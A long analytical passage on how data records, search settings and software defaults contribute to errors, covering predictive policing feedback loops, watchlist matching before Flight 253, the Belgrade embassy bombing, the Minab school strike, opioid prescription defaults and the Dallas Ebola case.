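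*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of one officer and two districts. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the records show two incidents in A and one in B. Each morning the officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, so A starts with a 2/3 chance. The officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district but can record crime only in the one they visit.

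If the first new incident is in A, the records stand at three to one and A's chance rises to 3/4. If it is in B, they stand at two each and A's chance falls to 1/2. The first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so A's average chance after the new incident is:

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

On average, then, the records never move back towards the correct answer of one half. In any single run, A's share drifts and eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With starting counts of two and one, A ends up with more than half of the patrols in three runs out of four, and more than 90% in about one run out of five.

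One extra incident matters much less when the history is longer. If the records started at 101 and 100, A's final share would usually be between 43% and 57%.

The result is more extreme if crime differs slightly between the districts. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them.

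### When victims report the crimes

Most crime records do not come from officers on patrol. A resident of B whose car is stolen will call the police even if no officer has visited for a month, and the call adds the missing theft to the records. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to their model. If reports count as much as the incidents officers find, and both districts have equal crime, their formula gives each district half of the patrols in the long run, whatever the initial records. If the crime rate is 11% in B and 10% in the other district, B gets 53.6% of the patrols, slightly more than its 52.4% share of crime.

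The remaining error is larger when the districts differ more or when the police rely more on incidents they find themselves. The model also assumes that victims are equally likely to report a crime everywhere, which is doubtful where people distrust the police. In simulations of PredPol itself, the researchers found that feedback distorted the predictions even with many reported crimes. They suggest that the software ignore some of the incidents officers discover, for example 90% of those found in a district where police spend 90% of their time.

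By 2019 Los Angeles was using PredPol only for car theft and theft from cars. Victims tend to report stolen cars, so this was a much safer use than predicting drug crime. Police also had little time to discover extra crimes in the boxes, since 74% of their visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, according to the Inspector General.

In a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three LAPD areas received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol. PredPol's algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst chose them on others, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested.

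Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but there was also more crime there. The rate of arrests per crime was about the same in two areas and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

This result counts against the idea that PredPol made arrests in Los Angeles more biased than they already were. It provides much less evidence about the feedback loop, because the trial switched between the two methods day by day. If patrols were slowly distorting the crime records, both the algorithm and the analysts would have been working from the same distorted data. Brantingham and colleagues also had no figures on stops that did not lead to arrest, and they acknowledge that arrests could have been biased under both methods. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original trial, and Brayne notes that its authors included co-founders and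 shareholders of PredPol.

### Predictions that nobody followed

Researchers can best test the accuracy of the predictions in places where police did not respond to them, because a patrol might prevent the predicted crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, happened to be such a place because it bought PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, but hardly used it.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if the right type of crime happened in the box during the right shift. Fewer than 0.5% were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

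These percentages make the software look worse than it was, because it made about 80 predictions a day while the city recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. Even if each crime had matched exactly one prediction, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. That is still poor for a tool meant to guide where officers went, especially since each prediction covered a shift of more than 11 hours. The test did not compare the software's predictions with those of local officers, who might have done better or worse.

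The crime reports also had gaps. One of the city's most common categories was "offenses not covered by other classes", which included public drinking, kidnapping, illegal dumping and alerts from gunshot detectors. Plainfield also recorded only the most serious offence in each incident. If a burglar killed a householder, the data omitted the burglary, so a correct prediction of it would have looked like a miss.

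The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes a Plainfield police captain as saying of the software, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." Officers reported being in only 129 of the 23,760 predicted places at the right time, and officials said all 129 were coincidences. The software therefore probably had almost no effect on what the Plainfield police noticed. At 11 other police departments, The Markup found that arrests in a predicted area were no more common on days when the software had made a prediction there. Those officers may also have ignored the predictions, or they may have driven past without arresting anyone.

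### After LASER and PredPol

Los Angeles ended what remained of LASER in April 2019, a month after the Inspector General published the review. It stopped using PredPol a year later. The police chief, Michel Moore, cited financial pressure from the pandemic, although the Inspector General had reported in 2019 that the department was getting the software free.

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. Geolitica had already begun to sell cheaper packages without predictions. These let police managers see where their officers had been and draw their own boxes, as the LAPD's analysts had done for LASER.

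Police platforms that search and link records raise a different legal question from crime forecasts, because they can draw in people nobody suspects. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed police to run automated analyses across their databases. Police in Hesse were already doing this with Palantir software. The court held that the laws set too low a threshold for using such software and put too few limits on the data and methods involved, but it did not ban the software itself.

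## Intelligence databases: a missed watchlist match and a misplaced embassy

A platform that searches several databases at once, like the one police used in Hesse, depends on entity resolution to link a person's records. Intelligence agencies need it on a larger scale. Many names in their records come from other alphabets, and a report may only partly identify someone. In 2009 a misspelled name hid the American visa of a man who later attacked an airliner.

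### Exact and approximate searches

An exact search finds only records with the same spelling as the search term. An approximate or "fuzzy" search also finds records with similar spellings. One way to measure similarity is to count the letters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one name into the other. Jon Hale and John Hale are one letter apart, so an approximate search for either would find both.

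But different people also have similar names. Suppose an airport screens 100,000 passengers a day against a watchlist, ten of the passengers are on the list, and staff need ten minutes to check each person the software flags. The figures in this table are invented.

| Matching rule | Listed passengers found | Listed passengers missed | Other passengers flagged | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
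| Same spelling | 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Up to one letter different | 8 | 2 | 300 | 51 |
| Up to two letters different | 9 | 1 | 3,000 | 502 |
| Up to two letters different, same birth year | 8 | 2 | 60 | 11 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the loosest finds three more people on the list and stops 2,980 more people who aren't. If one passenger in 50 shares the listed person's birth year, requiring that year to match removes most of these false alarms. But it also misses any listed passenger whose birth year someone mistyped.

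Software can instead treat the birth year as evidence. Suppose two records of the same person agree on the year 90% of the time, and records of different people agree 2% of the time. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 0.90/0.02, or 45, while disagreement multiplies them by 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth. The program does the same for the name, birthplace and passport number, and reports a match when the combined odds pass a threshold. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and lowering it means fewer misses but more false alarms.

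How loose a search should be depends on who is searching and why. An airport can't stop 3,000 people a day to catch one more. A consular officer looking up a single man can use a loose search, because reading through 30 near matches takes only a few minutes.

### What a listing required in 2009

American agencies kept suspects' names on a series of lists. More than 30 agencies and networks sent names to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), according to KPBS (2010), a public broadcaster. Congress had created the centre after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to bring terrorism intelligence together. Its staff entered the names in a general database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). The Terrorist Screening Center, led by the FBI, then decided which names belonged on the master watchlist and sent extracts to the agencies that screen travellers. To keep someone off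 a plane, officials also had to put them on the No Fly List.

Adding a person to the watchlist required enough biographical information to identify them and enough "derogatory" information to create a reasonable suspicion that they were involved in terrorism. Adding them to TIDE required less. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had a policy of not nominating people even for TIDE if its reports only partly identified them. For a man known only by part of his name, this policy had much the same effect as the missing identifier had for gunshot victims in Chicago.

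Lower standards would have meant more work for a small staff. KPBS reported that only dozens of people processed thousands of names a day. If 60 people handle 3,000 names in an eight-hour shift, they have less than ten minutes for each name. A longer watchlist also produces more false alarms at the airport, whatever the matching rule.

### The father's warning

On 18 November 2009, a Nigerian man told officers at the American embassy in Abuja that his son, 23-year-old Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, might have come under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. On 25 December, Abdulmutallab tried to set off a hidden explosive on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. The explosive caught fire without exploding, injuring him and two other passengers, and the crew restrained him.

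Two inquiries followed within five months. The White House (2010) published a summary of a review led by John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure, though most of its detail remains classified.

Abdulmutallab had a valid American visa. The State Department looked for one after his father's warning but concluded that he had none because his name was misspelled in the search. The software let the consular officer run a fuzzy search or search by passport number, and the committee thought that either would probably have found the visa. If exact search was the default, the software's design was partly to blame, but neither inquiry made clear in public whether it was.

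Even if the name search had found his visa, he might still have boarded the plane. According to the White House, officials would have revoked the visa only if the intelligence agencies had first put him on the watchlist. The committee replied that the State Department had its own duty to judge who was fit to enter the country, and could have revoked the visa on the embassy's information alone.

The embassy had recommended him for the No Fly List. Staff at CIA headquarters and NCTC decided there was enough against him for a TIDE record but not for any watchlist. The committee found that the staff had interpreted the standard too rigidly. They did not think they were allowed to give extra weight to a report from the field, even one based on a father's account of his own son.

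Between mid-October and late December, agencies had also gathered fragments about an attack that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning, and about a man they later believed to be Abdulmutallab. Combined with the father's warning, these would have met the standard. One office at the CIA's Counterterrorism Center searched a database that held the key reports, but it ran only a limited name search and missed them. NCTC's watchlist staff didn't search because they normally processed only the information they received.

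### Faults of software and faults of responsibility

The committee's findings make it possible to sort many of these failures by type.

| What went wrong | Type of fault | Would better search software have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The visa search missed a misspelled name | Use of software | The fuzzy search already existed |
| A CIA office ran too limited a name search | Use of software | Probably |
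| A CIA regional division did not search other databases | Software and responsibility | Probably, since its tools were poor |
| An FBI analyst's computer profile blocked relevant reports | Software settings | No, she needed access |
| The CIA sent out a key report only after the attack | Responsibility | No |
| NCTC's watchlist staff did no further research | Responsibility | Only if it searched without waiting for staff |
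| The NSA did not nominate people it had only partly identified | Policy | No |
| Analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen | Analysis | A little, perhaps |

The committee attributed two of the 14 failures to inadequate tools or wrong settings, and two more involved searches that staff ran too narrowly. Most of the others concerned rules, staffing, the distribution of reports or what analysts were looking for. The committee also found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every terrorist threat, a problem that is hard to fix with software. NCTC told the committee that no single body had sole responsibility for "connecting dots".

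The two inquiries' findings about separate databases can both be right, though they seem to disagree. The White House concluded that a lack of information sharing had not contributed, because the relevant analysts at the CIA and NCTC had access to the reports. The committee described fragmented databases that made the reports difficult to find. An analyst with permission to open several databases still has to think of searching each one and guess how the name is spelled there. Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, who added their own views to the committee's report, wrote that NCTC relied on its analysts' memories to link intelligence. Several analysts had told the committee that they struggled to fit such searches around their daily work.

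So the schema and the search tools made the miss more likely, but probably did not cause it on their own. The pattern was also less visible than it may now seem. Officials told the committee that these reports were among thousands, and that other threats had seemed more pressing. A search loose enough to link the fragments about Abdulmutallab would also have linked many unrelated ones, and neither inquiry published an estimate of how many.

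Russia's security service warned the FBI in 2011 about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in 2013. In 2014 the inspectors general of four American agencies reported that the warning gave two wrong dates of birth, and that the FBI's English translation spelled his surname "Tsarnayev". Either error would have been enough for a search that required an exact name and the right date to miss him. But a customs record produced an alert before he flew to Russia in January 2012, so the errors can't explain why nobody questioned him then. The inspectors general concluded that the agencies had generally shared information and followed procedures appropriately.

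### How the CIA located the wrong building

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit the building they were aimed at. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, CIA director Tenet (1999) explained to a House committee how his agency had chosen it.

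The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped equip the Yugoslav military. The CIA knew its address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. An officer consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, and none showed the directorate.

The officer therefore estimated its position from the street numbers. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, the American diplomat who presented the findings to the Chinese government, described the steps:

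1. Mark three buildings with known addresses, two hotels and a party headquarters, about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
2. Draw parallel lines from them across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. Assume that the numbers on Bulevar Umetnosti run in step with those on the parallel street, and read off where number 2 should be.

The address numbers did not line up from one street to the next, so the lines led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate. Soldiers use this technique to get a rough position in the field, and Tenet said nobody should use it to aim bombs.

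Staff then checked several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and other protected sites near the target. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still gave the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away, although American officials had visited the new building and it was in the phone book. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but it was mainly about something else, and nobody copied the address into a database.

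Tenet explained that the agencies built these databases "to catalog targets not non-targets", so embassies got little attention. Updating them was also unglamorous work, and managers often cut it first when money was short. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet had listed the state of the databases among his main concerns in a secret paper two months before the bombing.

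The schema could record the embassy's location, and the databases held one, but it was out of date. The problem was therefore mostly poor data, which resulted from a policy about what deserved updating.

The design of the target package may have mattered more. It gave coordinates without warning that an officer had estimated them, so the estimate looked the same as a surveyed position, just as Ray Dunn's 21 points in Los Angeles looked the same however the analyst had interpreted the rules. The CIA reviewed the proposal in three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. Reviewers at the military's European Command and the Joint Staff then assumed that the location was accurate. Tenet recommended that future proposals state how confident the agency was in a location and on what evidence.

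### Checks that read the same records

The target went through reviews in Europe and at the Pentagon, but the database reviews only compared the coordinates in the package with those that a mapping analyst had put into the database. Tenet called this process circular. The list of sites to avoid was no better as a check. Both it and the target database had the embassy's old address, and Pickering explained that the agencies had not built the list independently of the database.

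A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let d be the chance that the shared database is wrong about a protected building, r the chance that a reviewer overlooks the building even when the database is right, and k the number of reviewers. If reviewers miss the building whenever the database is wrong, and their own oversights are independent, the chance that they all miss it is:

P = d + (1 − d) × rᵏ

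Suppose the database has a 5% chance of being wrong about the building, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing it even when the database is right. One reviewer misses the building 9.75% of the time. Three reviewers who use the same database all miss it 5.01% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't bring this below 5%. If each of the three had a separate source with the same error rate, they would all miss it 0.09% of the time, or about once in 1,100 cases. Calling someone who had been to the building would help more than adding a fourth reviewer who uses the same database.

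An intelligence officer whose job had nothing to do with the target heard about it by chance, and remembered reading some years earlier that the directorate was a block away from the marked building. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples. That evening he found more support for his doubts, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night, and by the time he reached an officer in Naples, the plane was on its way. The people he spoke to thought he meant that the building belonged to the directorate and was still a legitimate target.

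Even this officer did not suspect that the building was an embassy. Tenet told Congress that nobody assembling the package would reasonably have asked where the Chinese embassy was. Heuer's method for weighing hypotheses would not have helped unless somebody had added the embassy to the list of possibilities.

A process like this can look reliable for a long time. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told the same hearing that this was the only one of 900 targets that planners had misidentified. Pickering said the long run of correct locations was part of the reason nobody questioned this one.

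### China's rejection of the explanation

China did not accept this account. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reported that Beijing refused Washington's apology, and also called the CIA's story "a little, well, goofy". Pickering acknowledged that many people in China believed the attack was deliberate.

Their suspicion had some basis. The embassy's address was public, and the only target the CIA had chosen on its own during the campaign turned out to be an embassy. The official story also shifted. At the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, intelligence officials stressed a 1997 map that showed the embassy at its old site, but Tenet later complained that people had made too much of the map.

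On the other side, Pickering argued that the bombing had damaged American aims, because the United States needed China's support at the United Nations to end the war. The House committee interviewed the officers at both ends of the phone calls and found what looked like simple miscommunication. An accident seems the better explanation, but nearly all the evidence comes from the government that dropped the bombs, and outsiders could not inspect the databases.

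### The school at Minab

After Belgrade, Tenet promised to give current databases a higher priority. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

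The Pentagon's inquiry has produced less public evidence than the inquiries into Flight 253 and Belgrade. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the war, submitted findings in April. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were still asking to see the findings. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and some of it may be wrong.

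The accounts agree most about the underlying record. The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" reached Central Command, it still labelled the building a military target. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which carries a CNN report, adds that Central Command used the agency's outdated information to create the strike coordinates.

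An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. If this account is right, the missing link was a design fault, because the people choosing targets did not see what the analyst had recorded. In Belgrade, by contrast, nobody had entered the embassy's new address in any targeting database.

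Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets at the start of the war, also bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the software used to develop targets. If so, the software did reveal a gap, and commanders went ahead anyway. But an alert about an entry's age is weaker than one about a school. If hundreds of old entries carry the same alert and most of the buildings haven't changed, people in a hurry will be tempted to ignore all the alerts.

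### What part AI played

The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude, and The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Many people immediately suspected that AI had picked the school.

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported the opposite view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base had probably been on a list of fixed targets that the military had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. They said human analysts had missed the changes in the images or failed to record them.

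By September, Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes of the school strike, along with flawed intelligence and old images, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reports. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

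These accounts are compatible. The building's entry was wrong years before the war, and none of this reporting establishes that an AI system created the error or chose the school. The reported failure is that people relied on Maven to catch the error, a form of deference to automated advice. Maven could have caught it only if it had a source outside the database to compare with the entry, such as the analyst's note or newer images.

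Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses, just as anyone could have found the Chinese embassy in the Belgrade phone book. Some targeting experts now want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it for the school.

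## Hospital records: default orders and separate screens

A hospital can come close to rerunning a prescribing decision with a different screen by changing one number on an order form, leaving everything else alone and counting what doctors prescribe. Several hospitals have done this with opioid painkillers. Their results are firmer evidence about defaults than an inquiry into a disaster can provide, because nobody can rerun the choice of a target.

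### How an electronic record presents a choice

An electronic health record holds a patient's history, test results and treatment, and staff also use it to order drugs and tests. When a doctor types the name of a painkiller for a woman with a broken wrist, the software may bring up an order with the dose, the instructions and the number of tablets already filled in. The doctor can change any of these or sign the order as it is.

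The software can also group orders into bundles. A bundle for suspected pneumonia might contain a chest X-ray, blood tests and an antibiotic, with some boxes already ticked. If the bundle leaves out a test, the doctor has to remember it unaided, as with a missing branch on the car diagram.

Nurses and doctors often start from different screens because they do different work. A nurse's screens might follow the intake interview, while a doctor's might open with symptoms and test results. Each can usually look at the other's pages, but few will do so for every patient during a night shift.

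### Changing the number of tablets

In 2015 two emergency departments in Philadelphia replaced their record system. The old system made clinicians type the number of opioid tablets. The new one listed an order for 10 tablets first and one for 20 second, and a further menu offered a default of 28. In *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018) compared 3,264 prescriptions for one common opioid before and after the switch. The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%.

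| Tablets prescribed | Change in share of prescriptions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | −5.0 |
| 10 | +22.8 |
| 11 to 19 | −13.3 |
| 20 | −6.7 |
| More than 20 | +2.3 |

The average number of tablets did not change. Some doctors who would once have typed 15 now gave 10, but others who would have typed 6 probably also gave 10. The second default also had an effect. After the switch, half of all prescriptions for more than 20 tablets were for exactly 28, up from 4%.

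One department switched to the new record system four weeks before the other. When Delgado and colleagues used the second department as a comparison for those weeks, the rise in 10-tablet prescriptions was even larger, at 27.8 points. News about opioids would have reached both departments, so it can't explain this. Each switch replaced the whole record system, so other features of the new software might have contributed, but it is hard to think of one that would make doctors favour both 10 and 28 tablets.

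Alexander Chiu and colleagues at Yale studied a bigger change in 2018. Yale's hospitals had cut the default for patients going home after surgery from 30 pills to 12. The amount of opioids prescribed fell by more than 15%, according to *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* (George, 2020). That reduction was useful but much smaller than the 60% cut in the default, so many surgeons must have overridden the new number or already been ignoring the old one. Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024), in *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, followed the same hospitals to 2021 and found that the reduction lasted. Neither result is strong evidence that the new default caused the drop, because American doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids during those years anyway.

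Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues dealt with that problem by randomising. In two Californian emergency departments, they set the default quantity for each of three opioid drugs to 5 tablets, 10, 15 or blank for four weeks at a time, in random order. When the default was blank, the clinician had to type a number. Nobody told the staff about the changes or the study. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 prescriptions with a recorded quantity. Each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription, or 0.08 in a model that adjusted for other factors.

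Cutting a default from 20 to 5 would therefore reduce the average number of tablets, which was 14.8 before the study, by about 2.9 on the first estimate and 1.2 on the second. Clinicians gave 1.8 fewer tablets when the default was 5 than when it was either 10 or 15, so lowering it from 15 to 10 seems to have had no effect.

This is good evidence that the default number on the form affected how much doctors prescribed, though it is less precise than 4,320 prescriptions might suggest. Montoy's team randomised the default by blocks of time, and nearly four-fifths of the prescriptions were for one drug, so most of the evidence comes from about ten blocks. Comparisons with the old settings are weaker still. The default had been 20 in one hospital and 12 in the other, so a difference in prescribing between defaults of 20 and 5 could partly reflect differences between the San Francisco and Oakland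 hospitals.

A larger randomised trial, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (2021), covered 36 clinical sites, 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. A default of 10 tablets significantly reduced the size of the first prescription, and patients did not use significantly more health services. But the total amount prescribed over the next 30 days did not differ significantly. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, or some patients may have come back for more. The evidence that the default reduces prescribing is therefore strong for the first prescription but much weaker for the total amount of opioids patients eventually receive.

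### Why doctors accept the number

A default might work for at least three reasons. Changing it takes effort. It can also look like advice from the hospital, which is close to Chiu's own view that a default resets a prescriber's idea of an appropriate amount. And a busy doctor may sign without noticing the number.

In the Philadelphia data, choosing 20 tablets took about as little work as choosing 10, yet prescriptions for 20 became less common. Effort alone doesn't explain this well. Doctors seem either to have treated the first number as a recommendation or not to have read past it. Inattention is a less likely explanation for the popularity of 28, because anyone who opened the further menu had already passed over both 10 and 20. They still chose a number that few people had typed before.

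Montoy's figure of 0.19 could mean that doctors copied the default in 19% of prescriptions and ignored it in the rest. It could also mean that every doctor moved about a fifth of the way towards the default, as people do when they adjust too little from an equal share. Copying would produce a spike at exactly the default, and Philadelphia had a large spike at 10. This favours copying, but doctors like round numbers, so some who only moved towards 10 may have ended up there too.

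Better evidence would come from a trial that removed one cause at a time. If the software displayed a suggested number but made the doctor type it, accepting the suggestion would take as much effort as rejecting it, and nobody could sign without looking. Any remaining effect would probably come from doctors treating the number as advice. Labeling a default as only an example would remove the advice but leave effort and inattention in place. The hospital in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* (Johnson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) announced its new default, which makes the causes harder to separate because staff respond to the message as well as the number. Montoy's study avoided this by not telling doctors about the changes, but they could still have taken each new number for hospital policy.

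How a hospital should fix a bad default depends on why doctors accept it. If they take it as advice, the hospital needs a better number, but if they don't notice it, leaving the box blank may be safer.

However, leaving the quantity blank also affects prescribing. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found that opioid prescribing fell after an emergency department in Memphis removed the default quantity for the opioid it prescribed most. The study compared four months before the change with four months after at one hospital, so other changes could have contributed. An earlier study, cited by Delgado and colleagues, found that prescribing increased after a hospital removed a default of 15. Without a default, doctors fall back on habit, so removing one helps only where the quantities they habitually prescribe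 are better than the default.

### A default that suits most patients

The case for defaults as a safety tool is strong. They cost almost nothing, work even when doctors are tired at the end of a shift, and leave doctors free to choose something else. Larger first prescriptions of opioids are associated with continued use, so even a small reduction may prevent some harm. Defaults can also have much bigger effects than they did on the number of tablets prescribed. Delgado and colleagues mention a change to defaults in primary care that raised the share of cheaper, generic drugs to over 98%. Few doctors overrode that default, perhaps because they rarely have a reason to insist on the brand.

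Since there is often a default number already, the hospital may as well choose it carefully. Delgado told George that 10% of emergency departments in a national survey had a default of 30 tablets, which he called far too high. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) describe a more sensible way to set the number in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*. Their hospital asked young patients how many doses they had taken after having their tonsils out, then cut the default from 30 to 12.

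But a default quantity based on typical patients can be wrong for a particular patient. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 90 need 10 tablets and the other ten need 20. With a blank box, doctors prescribe correctly for 70 of the 90 and eight of the ten. With a default of 10, they prescribe correctly for 88 of the 90 but only five of the ten. The hospital will see correct prescriptions rise from 78 to 93 and declare a success, even though fewer of the patients who need 20 tablets get the right number.

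Studies show signs of this trade-off. *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) found that quantities varied more after one emergency department removed a default of 20. The paper suggests that doctors may have been matching the amount more closely to the injury. After another hospital system cut its post-surgery default from 12 pills to eight, refills rose by 2.3%, according to Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing*. Women and non-White patients received smaller amounts on average and needed more refills, a difference that an overall average would hide. The Californian trial could not have found such a drawback because it did not track patients' pain or return visits.

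When AI systems draft clinical notes and orders, the default is a whole page instead of one number. The tablet trials are only a rough guide to how doctors will treat such a draft. Anyone can check the number 10 in a second, but checking a page against a 20-minute conversation takes work, so the effort of checking should matter more than it did in the trials. A draft can also leave something out, such as a trip abroad that the patient mentioned in passing, and the doctor may sign a fluent note without noticing the omission.

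Montoy's design would suit this question well. Researchers could randomly include or omit a relevant fact from the draft and measure how often it reached the signed note. Asking doctors whether they edited the draft would reveal much less, since a doctor can correct the wording and still overlook the missing trip.

### The travel history in Dallas

A missed travel history contributed to a disaster in 2014, although a nurse had recorded it correctly. At 10:30 p.m. on 25 September, Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia, came to the emergency department of Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas with a fever, a headache and abdominal pain. He told a nurse he had been in Africa, and the nurse recorded this. A doctor diagnosed sinusitis and sent him home about five hours after he arrived. He returned by ambulance on 28 September and became the first person diagnosed with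 Ebola in the United States. He died on 8 October. Two nurses who had cared for him caught the virus but survived.

On 2 October the hospital announced that it had found a flaw in its record system. Health Data Management's *Texas Health Resources Does a Turnaround on EHR Flaw* reprints the statement, which said that nurses and doctors had separate workflows and that the travel history would not automatically appear in the doctor's. The travel question was in the nurses' workflow because it was part of a procedure for giving flu vaccines. The next evening, without explaining what had changed, the hospital said that there had been no flaw and that the travel history had been available to everyone, "including within the physician's workflow".

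In Health Data Management's *Epic Defends Integrity of EHR System at Texas Hospital*, Carl Dvorak, president of Epic, the company that made the software, said that the note was "obviously" on the doctor's opening screen. The doctor, Joseph Howard Meier, told the Dallas Morning News that it "was not easily visible in my standard workflow". His answers appear in Health Care Renewal (2014), a blog critical of medical software. Both men and the hospital had an interest in their own versions.

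The hospital's parent company then asked four doctors and a nurse, led by a former chief executive of the Mayo Clinic, to review the case. KUT's *Independent Review Says Texas Health Presbyterian Was Not Prepared For Ebola* (2015) reports that they received only their travel costs. *Expert panel on what went wrong at THR* (Monegain, 2015) quotes their findings at length, and these support the hospital's first account more than its second. All the clinical staff could open the travel history, but it was in the flu screening part of the record, beyond the standard assessment screen, and reaching it took "extra and non-intuitive steps". The hospital was therefore right in its second statement that the information was available, but a doctor had to look for it.

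Meier had little reason to look. The hospital group's chief clinical officer told WGBH (2014) that Meier had asked Duncan where he lived and Duncan had given a local address, so the doctor's part of the record described Duncan as being from the Dallas area. The answer was reasonable, and without it Meier might have asked another question.

According to Relias Media's *A tragedy of errors* (2015), a prompt in the record did direct the nurse to tell the doctor about the travel in person, but the nurse did not. The panel attributed this to the information already being in the record. In other institutions, people talk to each other to make up for poor software, but here the record seems to have made talking feel unnecessary.

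Staff also missed warnings that were easier to see. Duncan's temperature reached 103°F while he was in the department. Meier said afterwards that this was in the chart but he had not seen it. Duncan's score for signs of severe infection rose to three out of four. The software shows any score of two or more in red on a board that the whole team can see, but nobody acted on it. VOA reported that the panel could not tell why no one examined Duncan again before he left.

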